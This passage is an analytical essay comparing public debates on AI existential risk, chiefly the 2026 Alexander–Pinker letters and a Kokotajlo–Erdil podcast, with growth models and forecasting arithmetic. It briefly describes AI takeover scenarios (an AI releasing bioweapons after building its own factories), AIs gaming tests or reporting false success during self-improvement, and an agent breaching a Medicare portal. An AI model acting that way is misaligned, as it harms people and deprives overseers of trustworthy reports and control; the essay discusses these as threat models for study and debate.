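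The exchange was heated partly because of what else was happening that month. Coxon's post had set off a backlash on social media, which *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) attributed largely to industry insiders and political groups. Part of the backlash was aimed at the people who worry about AI rather than at their arguments. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), for example, accused the rationalist community, the circle around Yudkowsky, of incubating abusive experiments and race science, and argued that this matters now that its alumni want the public's trust.

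Alexander thought Pinker had joined in, by making or promoting claims that people fear AI because they are male, or that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that he had criticized ideas and never Alexander, and he apologized for any accidental offence. But Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprints a passage in which he wrote that the people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. This criticizes how a group thinks, and its members could reasonably take it personally.

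### What could a stage have added?

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) objected that formal debates with an audience vote reduce a complicated question to two answers, favor zingers and gotchas, bring out the psychology of dominance, and depend on who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one such debate, on whether humankind's best days lie ahead. Malcolm Gladwell, on the other side, opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker's side won, but he did not think anyone had found the event edifying.

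The 2023 Munk vote, with its vague resolution and emailed ballots, is a good example of the first and last problems. But these are objections to the vote. Without one, the speakers don't have to reduce the subject to two answers, and a lopsided audience has no result to distort. Quick retorts also help a speaker less in a long conversation.

Pinker had already tried that format. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* recall that he debated the danger of AI with Stuart Russell on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. His letter is therefore a strong case against the event he thought Alexander was proposing, but a weaker one against meeting Alexander at all.

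Pinker also objected to betting money on the debate, as Alexander had wanted, and asked whether bets shouldn't be "over verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He was right, because a bet on the swing in the Munk vote would have paid the skeptics even though they may not have persuaded anybody.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander agreed that debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He joked that he had proposed one only because California doesn't allow duels. He wanted to read Pinker's own words to him on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

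The joke had a serious purpose. A well-known writer can publish a bad prediction and never mention it again, but has to respond if an opponent reads it out on stage. For example, an opponent in Toronto could have read out LeCun's admission to Griffiths that his safe design was untested. However, Alexander also looked forward to watching Pinker "squirm", which is the contest for dominance that Pinker disliked. Debating on stage also tests composure as well as honesty. Alexander had never debated in public, while Pinker has spent decades on stages, so Pinker might have answered badly and still come out ahead.

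Alexander and Pinker each quoted the other in print. Alexander reproduced some of Pinker's old predictions with their dates. The first part of Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), headed "Really? Really?", opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors.

Print also makes mistakes easier to catch. Pinker wrote that Alexander had given no dates for extinction, but that the most likely year in AI 2027 was 2027, then six weeks away. AI 2027 gave that year for when somebody would build AI about as capable as people. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, the killing happens in mid-2030. Readers can scroll up to the quotation and notice the error, which listeners would have had little chance of doing.

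A letter writer can't insist on an answer, though. Alexander waited 48 days for Pinker's reply, and Pinker decided what it would cover. Because the letters had no length limit, they also strayed to other subjects. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review in the novelist's voice, describes a quarrel over whether machines can suffer, a question with little bearing on whether AI will kill people. Alexander cited a "pain vector" inside an AI and compared skeptics to surgeons who once cut infants without anesthesia, while Pinker called concern for a machine's suffering "depraved".

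Exchanging letters did not get rid of audience selection either. Two days before Pinker's refusal, Quillette published *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026), which treats an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal as a sign that the real danger is mundane. Two days after Alexander's reply, it ran an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). Alexander wrote for readers of his own blog. But each man linked to the other's letter, so readers could find both sides.

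### Is intelligence one quantity that can keep rising?

The argument had begun four years earlier, in June 2022, when Pinker, Alexander, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and several others discussed by email whether larger versions of GPT-3 would eventually do all the intellectual work that people do. According to Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker was more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. New Savanna (2022) recounts that Pinker wanted to know what mechanisms would make up a superintelligence and complained that Aaronson was offering him "superpowers" instead.

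In his September 2026 letter, Pinker wrote that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans and AI, ending up with "perfect omniscience". He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that can know only what somebody has found out by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied that his argument needed only a much simpler claim. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass people. He conceded that progress will eventually level off, but he knew of no good reason to expect that to happen just short of human ability.

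Alexander then reviewed Pinker's record, tracing his doubts about further progress back to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected larger models to get this right and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do it. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI could not tell that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that it would "improve exponentially". Alexander answered with a graph of AI progress since then and the Navier-Stokes proof.

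Pinker had asked for verifiable predictions, and he lost on them. The results are good evidence that he underestimates how far current methods can go, and they make the first step in the case for existential risk more credible, but they don't test the later steps. Alexander was right about trophies, but his most alarming forecast is not due until 2030.

The more theoretical part of the dispute was about *g*, the general factor of intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarize the pattern with a model such as

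score on test *i* = *λᵢ* × *g* + *sᵢ*

where *sᵢ* is whatever is specific to that test, *λᵢ* is how strongly the test depends on *g*, and everything is in standard units. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their two *λ*s. If both are 0.7, the correlation is 0.49.

Pinker accepts *g* for humans, and Alexander tried to extend it to animals and AI models. He cited studies that found a similar factor in rats, in primates and across animal species, and suggested that it might depend on something as basic as the number of neurons. Among AI models, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

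Pinker had already answered this in the 2022 comments that Aaronson published, where he called *g* "completely irrelevant to AI, AI scaling, and AI safety" and useful only for studying how individuals differ. He has a point, since *g* summarizes correlations and does not explain how any mind solves a problem. Newer AI models have more computing power and training data than older ones, so most of their abilities would rise together even if those abilities had nothing else in common. Large cities similarly have more hospitals, theaters and burglars than small ones, but nobody thinks a single substance produces all three.

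But Pinker's conclusion still doesn't follow. A system can be dangerous if it is far better than people at planning, programming, persuasion and biology, whether those abilities share one underlying factor or have four separate ones. It doesn't have to be good at everything, let alone omniscient. Alexander could have made his argument without *g*.

Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is more of a problem for proponents, and the trophies and Navier-Stokes don't address it, because anyone clever enough can solve those problems by thinking. Many others need a laboratory. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes into thinking and half into waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the project in

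0.5 / 1,000 + 0.5 ≈ 0.5

of the original time, so research would go only twice as fast. A clever AI could do better than that by choosing its experiments well or running many at once, but it could not skip them. This is a reason to doubt a takeover within weeks. It is much less of a reason to doubt one within ten years.

Intelligence could also keep rising without becoming all-powerful if each increase were worth less than the last. The writer Richard Hanania had argued for such diminishing returns and then discussed them with Pinker by email. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania reports that his conversations with Pinker and Robin Hanson "shifted my views quite a bit". He was already leaning their way, but it may have helped that he was writing to Pinker in private, with no honor to defend.

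In his November letter, Pinker still treated intelligence as a mechanism. Robbins gave him a point for this and asked Alexander, "Smarter at what?" That is a fair question, and a list of the abilities that would make an AI dangerous, with a test for each, would have given the two men something to check and met Pinker's old demand for mechanisms.

### Would a more capable AI have goals that harm us?

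In September Pinker stood by his description of most doomer scenarios as "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses human bodies as raw material. Like Bostrom's grains of sand, it illustrates the orthogonality thesis, and ridiculing the illustration does not refute the thesis.

Pinker has long suspected that people are projecting human drives onto software. A commenter on the 2022 exchange quotes his phrase about a tool that develops "an alpha-male lust for domination" and complains that he shows no familiarity with instrumental convergence. LeCun had made a similar argument in Toronto, using orangutans as an example. Instrumental convergence is an answer to both men because it doesn't require an AI to enjoy power.

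According to Robbins, Alexander gave a more mundane reason to expect trouble. He argued that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, because it draws the wrong general lesson from its training or finds a shortcut to the reward, as the agent with the bucket over its head did. This is a better argument than the paperclip argument, since engineers see small cases of the problem all the time. But it shows only that some goals will be unintended. Examples of clumsy agents don't show whether most unintended goals are deadly, which Wolfram had asked Yudkowsky two years earlier.

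Pinker also made a practical argument that did not depend on an AI's goals. According to Robbins, Pinker sees AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard against an apocalypse, because an AI that killed everyone would soon lose power. Alexander replied that people will hand control of both to the machines.

The *AI 2027* passage that Pinker mocked already allows for his objection. The AI in the story spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and kills people only once it has no more use for them. If that is possible, an AI's dependence on humans delays the danger without removing it. The disagreement is then about how long it would take to build an economy that runs without people, and whether anyone would notice and stop it.

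Three months sounds very fast for replacing the world's chip factories, power stations and mines, and Pinker's skepticism on this point seems well placed. The work would also be hard to hide. But Alexander's argument requires only that people consent to it, and companies have an obvious reason to automate a factory if it saves money. Alexander and Pinker could have bet on what share of chip production or power generation will run without human workers in five years, which is closer to their disagreement than any audience vote.

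Four days after his last letter, Pinker discussed the subject on a podcast with a sympathetic host. The episode description for *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) includes the question "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?" Most proponents of the view that AI threatens humanity would say no, so even after two months of letters the question did not address their argument.

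### "Moods with decimal points"

Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at one in five to one in three. He remarks that this is higher than the chance a prediction market gives Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. In Robbins's summary, Pinker dismissed such figures as "moods with decimal points".

The phrase is unfair to Alexander, whose wide range has no decimal points and openly reflects his uncertainty. But forecasting extinction does differ from forecasting Rubio's nomination. Traders who are wrong about a nomination lose money, and over hundreds of elections anyone can check whether events priced at 25 percent happen about a quarter of the time, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way.

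Waiting will not settle it either. Suppose one person gives a 25 percent chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1 percent, and that an observer trusts them equally. If humanity is still here in 2036, the evidence favors the second person by only

0.99 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3 to 1

and the observer should raise their trust in that person from 50 to 57 percent. If humanity is gone, there is no observer. So a forecaster could be badly wrong about this for a whole career without the outcome doing much to show it.

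Alexander is aware of the general problem. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), published four days before Pinker's last letter, he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody yet knows how well this carries over to other kinds, including *conditional* questions about what would happen if some other event occurred. One such question, which is especially hard to score, is how likely extinction would be if companies built superintelligence.

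He also cited other people's estimates. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Pinker could answer that these estimates, even when averaged, only express moods. The survey is better evidence against his 2023 suggestion that the worry is a habit of rationalists and effective altruists, since those two communities are unlikely to include half the field.

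In that 2023 passage Pinker had a more specific complaint, which was that the argument for doom is a chain of one dubious assumption after another. Yet five assumptions that are each 80 percent likely, given the ones before, have a

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

chance of all being true, which is the top of Alexander's range. At 50 percent each the result is 3 percent. Calling the assumptions dubious does not tell a reader which of these is nearer the truth, and the difference matters a great deal for what governments should do. Pinker needs numbers for this as much as Alexander does, or at least a statement of which link he thinks is weakest. "Preposterous" is an estimate too, only a less precise one.

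### How far apart were they on policy?

Robbins thought the two had far less to argue about than their tone implied. "You agree that this machine is dangerous," Robbins wrote in the review, adding that both want governments to regulate AI and neither wants to ban it. Robbins scored the debate two and a half points to one in Pinker's favor, but thought that both had wasted their readers' time and that the public saw "a frightened man and a calm man" and had little idea what they were arguing about.

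Alexander and Pinker do agree, but less than Robbins suggests. According to the same review, Alexander sees only two futures: either alignment research succeeds, or minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. He can hold that view and still oppose a ban today if he would support one only when research fails. Pinker doesn't need a fallback because he finds that failure far-fetched.

Their preferred rules differ for the same reason. Pinker's safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, whereas Alexander wants limits on computing power. Liability suits a case like a breached Medicare portal, where there is a victim to compensate and a company to pay. Tegmark had already raised the limits of this approach with Dean Ball, asking who would collect the money if everyone was dead. A limit on computing power could in principle prevent that kind of disaster, but it would also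 hold back medicine and science every year it was in force, which is a large loss if Pinker is right about the danger.

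## Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026: a debate about odds and dates

On November 27, 2026, Dwarkesh Patel released a podcast conversation between two forecasters he had invited to debate each other. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and works at the AI Futures Project, which published it. Ege Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two "ended up agreeing on a lot more than I expected."

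Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's summary lists Erdil's estimate as around 20 percent and Kokotajlo's as more than 50 percent. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a slightly lower estimate of 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.

Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he expected people to lose control to misaligned AIs within a couple of years unless somebody slowed the AI companies down substantially. He did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then. Permanent loss of control would still count as an existential catastrophe, even if people survived.

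The two men had once been much further apart. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Erdil recalled comparing forecasts with Kokotajlo and another forecaster, Ajeya Cotra, in November 2023. Cotra expected to wait about three times as long as Kokotajlo, and Erdil about nine times as long. In 2025 Erdil was running Mechanize, a startup that aimed to automate all work. Patel was an investor. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* describes Erdil and his co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, as expecting to wait until 2045 or later and finding an intelligence explosion implausible. By November 2026 Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years at up to one in five.

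They had also been due to meet in October, on a panel in San Francisco organized by Jane Street, which had hosted a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011. Patel ran an advertisement that presented the panel as a return to the question of that debate. The other panelists were Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Jaime Sevilla, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Ron Minsky, who co-heads technology at Jane Street, was to host. Jane Street does not appear to have published a recording.

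### Can AI research speed up without more chips?

Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, the supply of computing power stays fixed and the only new data is generated by AI. Better AIs use the same chips more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AIs. The loop continues through many powers of ten before it dies down, producing something like ten years of progress in six months.

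A simple model from the economics of growth shows what the scenario depends on. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking developers get from each chip. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling *A* also doubles the research effort. Two numbers determine what happens next:

- *λ* is the return to research effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2 to the power *λ*.
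- *β* is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of *A* divides the rate of progress by 2 to the power *β*.

The growth rate *g* of software efficiency is then proportional to the product of the two effects:

*g* ∝ *A*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*) = *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If it is smaller, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. Suppose that *β* is 1 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes four months:

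| | *λ* = 1.2 | *λ* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | Takes about 13% less time | Takes about 23% more time |
| Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain | About 23 months | About 10 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both columns, but extra research effort achieves more in one than in the other, so a thousandfold gain takes two years instead of ten. The acceleration depends only on the difference between *λ* and *β*, so it doesn't require a *λ* above 1, which may look too generous because human researchers who join a crowded field often duplicate each other's work. A *λ* of 0.8 with a *β* of 0.6 would produce the same acceleration as the first column.

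The model also shows why Erdil wanted evidence that the loop would keep going. Ten years of progress in six months is a twentyfold speedup. With *λ* at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the rate of progress by only 15 percent. To reach that speed by itself, the loop would need about 22 doublings, or a roughly three-million-fold gain in efficiency, and the software might run into a limit long before then.

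Kokotajlo's side replies that automation would also bring a sudden jump at the start. AIs doing research can work around the clock, and Patel estimates that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. If replacing people immediately made research five times faster, the feedback loop would have to supply only another factor of four, which takes ten doublings instead of 22.

In his opening answer, Kokotajlo said that companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and he named 2028 or 2029 as alternatives. He thought that progress would then more likely than not accelerate a lot, and that weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for enormous amounts of data, would "melt away relatively quickly."

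Suppose that both men gave automation by the end of 2028 a 75 percent chance. To get above 50 percent overall, Kokotajlo would have to think that automation had more than a 67 percent chance of setting off an explosion in time. Erdil would have to put that chance at only about 27 percent to reach his overall 20 percent. The 75 percent is invented, but Erdil's explanation suggests that they disagreed mostly about the second step, from automation to explosion.

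### What the evidence can show

Erdil argued that the available evidence did not justify high confidence in the feedback loop. About three weeks earlier, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, had published some of the best evidence that AI was speeding up research. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's rate of progress on well-scoped tasks had doubled in a year. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. By that estimate, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

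This large effect makes Kokotajlo's first forecast more credible, but it is less relevant to Erdil's doubt. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup in late 2025, but compute still grew at its usual rate, so Anthropic was not working with a fixed supply of chips. METR also relied on private data and on Anthropic's own index of AI capability, which outsiders cannot check.

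The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas were more skeptical. According to Smith, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of self-improving AI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely but does not rule one out. In the first column of the table, ideas also get harder to find, but progress still accelerates because research effort grows fast enough to compensate. A skeptic has to show that *β* is larger than *λ*, not just that it is above zero.

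Both numbers are hard to measure from past data because companies added researchers, chips and money at the same time, and nobody can easily separate what each contributed. The most useful test would hold computing power fixed, let AI do more and more of the research, and record whether each doubling of efficiency took less time than the one before.

In September, the writer Ramez Naam had made a similar case on Smith's blog against an explosion. Naam argued that AI could still automate only short pieces of the research process, that each improvement in AI would speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress would require exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report and Garicano and Imas's own data have since weakened that last point. His other points still hold, and the one about computing power is close to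 Erdil's.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes an experiment that Patel paid for and ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement in *pre-training*, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from filtering it well and generating more of it artificially. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so AI systems doing research might be able to as well. That helps Kokotajlo's case, because a shortage of new human writing would be less of an obstacle. However, generating and testing data also uses chips, and the software-only scenario assumes that the supply of chips does not grow.

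One section of the conversation is headed "Misalignment itself will slow down RSI", where RSI stands for *recursive self-improvement*, or AI improving AI. This is plausible, because if an AI doing research games its tests, or reports success on work that doesn't hold up, its employer gets less progress from the same effort, which in the model means a lower *λ*. But this may not be reassuring. An AI can cheat most easily on the work people find hardest to check, and it is usually harder to check whether a new model is safe than whether it is more capable. Misalignment could therefore slow safety research more than the research that makes AI powerful.

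### Would AIs that are nice now stay nice?

Patel identified another important crux, and he and his guests spent about 20 minutes discussing how future AIs would treat people once the AIs far outnumbered and outthought them, and how relevant it was that current AIs mostly seem pretty nice. Kokotajlo expected misaligned AIs to end up in charge if companies kept going at full speed, so he cannot have put much trust in their present good behavior. By contrast, according to Metacast, Erdil and Besiroglu thought in 2025 that the whole "alignment" framing was wrong.

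The good behavior of current AI systems is some evidence about how future ones will behave. Companies train these systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, and if they build the next generation in much the same way, it will probably resemble this one. The old arguments about an AI with a randomly chosen goal gave little reason to expect systems as agreeable as today's.

But today's AIs work under supervision and usually have little to gain from turning against anyone. People have never observed how an AI behaves when it knows it could take over. The number of friendly conversations is also less reassuring than it seems, because copies of one model share the same training. A million pleasant exchanges are closer to a single observation of that model's character than to a million separate ones.

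The speed of research matters here as well. Suppose that AIs design their own successors, and that each generation has a 95 percent chance of passing on its concern for people. After ten generations, the chance that the concern has survived is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60 percent

If ten generations of AIs take 20 years, people have time to notice a change and correct it, but if they take one year, AIs may be doing most of the checking. Someone who came to agree more with Kokotajlo about the intelligence explosion would therefore have reason to be less confident that AIs will stay nice, even without learning anything new about their character.

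The speakers also discussed whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. People generally accept that later generations will outnumber them, know more and run the world, but they don't accept the same from a conquering army. The comparison affects what someone should count as a disaster, because a person who thinks of AIs as descendants may not mind if they end up in charge, provided they treat humans well. It doesn't help predict whether AIs will treat humans well. Human children inherit much of their parents' nature and depend on them for years, whereas an AI gets its character from a training process that engineers only partly understand.

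### Is it too early to pause?

Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that 20 and 50 percent are not hugely different. They thought society needs a workable plan either way for a world AI may soon transform. They also agreed that if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

They still disagreed about what to do now. Kokotajlo forecast a loss of control if nobody slows the companies down, which makes slowing them the obvious remedy. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, apparently for the reason given in the episode's subtitle: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake".

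A sensible argument supports it. A pause needs public support, which may not last. If governments stop AI development before most people see why, companies and voters will push them to restart it, and support for another pause may be harder to win when the danger is greater. Researchers would also have less to study if a pause came before the systems they most need to understand exist.

Patel's previous guest, Paul Christiano, had argued the opposite. Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down, and put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets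 from theft. He argued that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and a company that saw its own models going wrong would then feel unable to stop.

Whether it is safe to wait depends on who is right about speed. In the example with *λ* at 1.2, the first five doublings of efficiency take about 15 months and the next five take less than 8. People who wait for unmistakable evidence of an explosion would have to act during those last five doublings, with rules and ways to enforce them already agreed. With *λ* at 0.7, the second five doublings take more than seven years, and Erdil's patience is much less risky. But he gives the fast case a chance of up to 20 percent, which is high enough to justify preparing a pause even if it is too early to begin one.

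Christiano's concern and the speakers' agreement about China are also compatible when it comes to preparation. Companies can guard their models more closely without anyone treating China as an enemy, and a treaty would be easier to enforce if neither side could steal the other's work.

### Predictions for 2027

Near the end, Patel asked for predictions about the following year. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expected AIs that could beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. He also expected AIs to control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at about human speed.

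Kokotajlo and Erdil gave dates for different milestones, so the gap between their dates is an imperfect measure of their disagreement. By that measure they seem as far apart as they were in 2023, since Erdil's 13-year wait is many times longer than Kokotajlo's. A median also doesn't show how likely a forecaster thinks a much earlier date is. Erdil could put a 20 percent chance on an explosion in the next two years and still expect a long wait if it doesn't happen. Kokotajlo's prediction was less confident than it sounds, because AI research would have to be automated first, and he had put the chance of that happening in 2027 only slightly above even.

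Other people who take the risk seriously were a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's latest update, which had brought its dates much closer. But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50 percent, though not by much, and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He thought a good plan should work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

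Erdil's forecasts are specific enough to check. Someone could pick 100 games from Steam at random and see how many an AI finishes. But they would do little to show which of the two men is right, since Kokotajlo would presumably expect an AI near superintelligence to manage games and laundry too. The forecast for 2029 is a better test. Suppose that an observer trusts both men equally and takes their figures as 50 and 20 percent. If the explosion happens, the evidence favors Kokotajlo by

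0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 to 1

and the observer's trust in him should rise to about 71 percent. If it doesn't, the evidence favors Erdil by 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, and trust in Erdil should rise to about 62 percent. That would leave plenty of room for argument, but it is still more than anyone could learn by waiting to see whether Alexander or Pinker is right about extinction, and it takes only two years.

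### Patel changes his mind

Patel was no longer neutral when he hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil. On November 13, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thought that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

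He said his views had changed over three months, during which he had been "debating people about this question, both on and off the podcast." He gave equal prominence to watching AI's progress in fields where a computer or a person can check the answer, and to thinking about what that progress implied for AI research.

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), an episode of the podcast released on September 11, Patel talked with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the episode, reports that all three found it quite credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years. Schulman thought that in three or four years (2029 or 2030), AI might outdo top human experts at all work done on a computer. Patel's new date is very close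 to this.

The guests also gave him reasons for doubt. When asked why an explosion might not have happened by 2036, Millidge said AI might do brilliantly on tests and still fail in the real world. Schulman had noticed that new models amaze people at first and then seem dull, and thought this cycle might repeat more often than people expect. O'Neill suspected that further progress might need a new kind of system that current AI can't invent.

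Most of the evidence in Patel's essay came from outside these conversations. Besides METR's report, he cited OpenAI's figures showing that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Both figures measure how much the companies use AI, and a company can use much more AI without getting proportionally more out of it.

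AI's progress in mathematics seems to have impressed him most. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by September 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was proving things without showing much ability to ask deep questions or open new fields. Patel answered that this mattered less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the theory it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method makes a model better, and they can find out by trying it.

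Cindy Wu disputed the comparison on X, replying that someone first has to define "better" in a way that an AI can't game, and that this is most of the work. Patel responded with several measures, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one that knows only what people had written by 1700 could work out general relativity. These are good tests of a finished system, but they are harder to use thousands of times a day to guide research. O'Neill's worry about inventing a new kind of system also applies to them.

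Erdil's objection also applies to Patel's forecast. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years. But OpenAI used far more computing power for GPT-6 than for GPT-3, and even brilliant researchers can't produce six years' worth of chips in one year. Better software would have to make up the difference. Two weeks after his essay, Patel asked Erdil about this, and Erdil still thought the evidence that it could was too weak.

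## What each format rewarded

Kokotajlo and Erdil had no vote to win, so neither lost anything by agreeing that 20 percent and 50 percent are not hugely different. If LeCun had said something similar to Tegmark in Toronto, he would have been helping the other side. Pinker made a broader complaint of this kind when he refused to debate Alexander. The events differed enough in their rules to allow a rough comparison, with approximate speaking times:

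| Event | Time per speaker | Question | Vote | Moderator | Crux reached | Main concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011 | 45 minutes | Resolution on who gains | Before and after | Ran the vote | Whether gains would be local | Both: faster progress in AI alone makes a local lead likelier |
| Munk Debate, 2023 | 20 minutes | Resolution of fact | Before and after | Ran timed rounds | Nearly: LeCun's untested design | Skeptics: the risk is not zero |
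| Hotz and Yudkowsky, 2023 | 45 minutes | Open | None | Rarely intervened | Whether AIs could trust each other | Hotz: AI may pass people at every task within ten years |
| Leahy and Verdon, 2024 | Over an hour | Open | None | Hardly intervened | Late: whether to trust strong institutions | Verdon: growth is not all he values |
| Wolfram and Yudkowsky, 2024 | Two hours | Open | None | Let them digress | Late: whether most goals are deadly | Wolfram: AI will probably have unintended goals |
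| Tegmark and Ball, 2025 | Half an episode | Policy: a ban | None | Asked for p(doom)s | Whether a regulator could stay narrow | Ball: lawsuits can't deal with extinction |
| Soares at Harvard, 2026 | 13-minute talk, then answers | Survey on odds | Survey before and after | Raised the objections | No opponent | No opponent |
| Shapira and challengers, 2026 | 2 to 5 minutes a turn | Three claims | Flags only | Host was a debater | Whether one project would win | Shapira: one winner is as plausible as many |
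| Alexander and Pinker, 2026 | No limit, in print | Open | None | None | Partly: what intelligence is | Alexander: progress will level off eventually |
| Kokotajlo and Erdil, 2026 | Half an episode | Odds and dates | None | Chose the questions | Whether software alone can drive an explosion | Both: their odds are not far apart |

The four speakers in Toronto had little time and conceded almost nothing. But more time did not guarantee a crux. Wolfram and Yudkowsky needed almost three hours to reach the subject of an AI's goals, while Hanson and Yudkowsky found their crux in ninety minutes, even with a vote at the end. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a head start from spending half of 2008 working out where they disagreed. The debates in the table differ in speakers, length and scoring all at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one rule. It is easier to work out what each rule encourages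 a speaker to do.

### A yes-or-no resolution

To vote on a resolution, audience members have to turn a probability into a yes or no. If their estimates of existential risk are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, and each person votes yes when their own estimate is above 10 percent, half the room supports the resolution. A speaker can increase support to 75 percent by raising everyone's estimate by 5 percentage points, or by persuading everyone to lower their threshold to 5 percent, which requires no argument about AI. Tegmark tried to lower the threshold when he said in his closing remarks that any chance above zero was enough.

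In a broadcast defending its format, Open to Debate (2022) admitted that a single question with time limits is "entirely an artificial setup" and a competition. But it said that a little structure and a few rules, such as staying on the point, help people argue in good faith. The podcast debates lend this some support. Without a resolution to keep them on the subject, Leahy and Verdon took almost an hour to get to AI.

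A resolution that stated a probability and a date would keep most of the benefit. If the Munk motion had been that AI has at least a 10 percent chance of ending or permanently crippling civilization by 2100, Tegmark could not have changed how much risk he had to show, and Mitchell would have had to address the second half of the century.

### Scoring by swing

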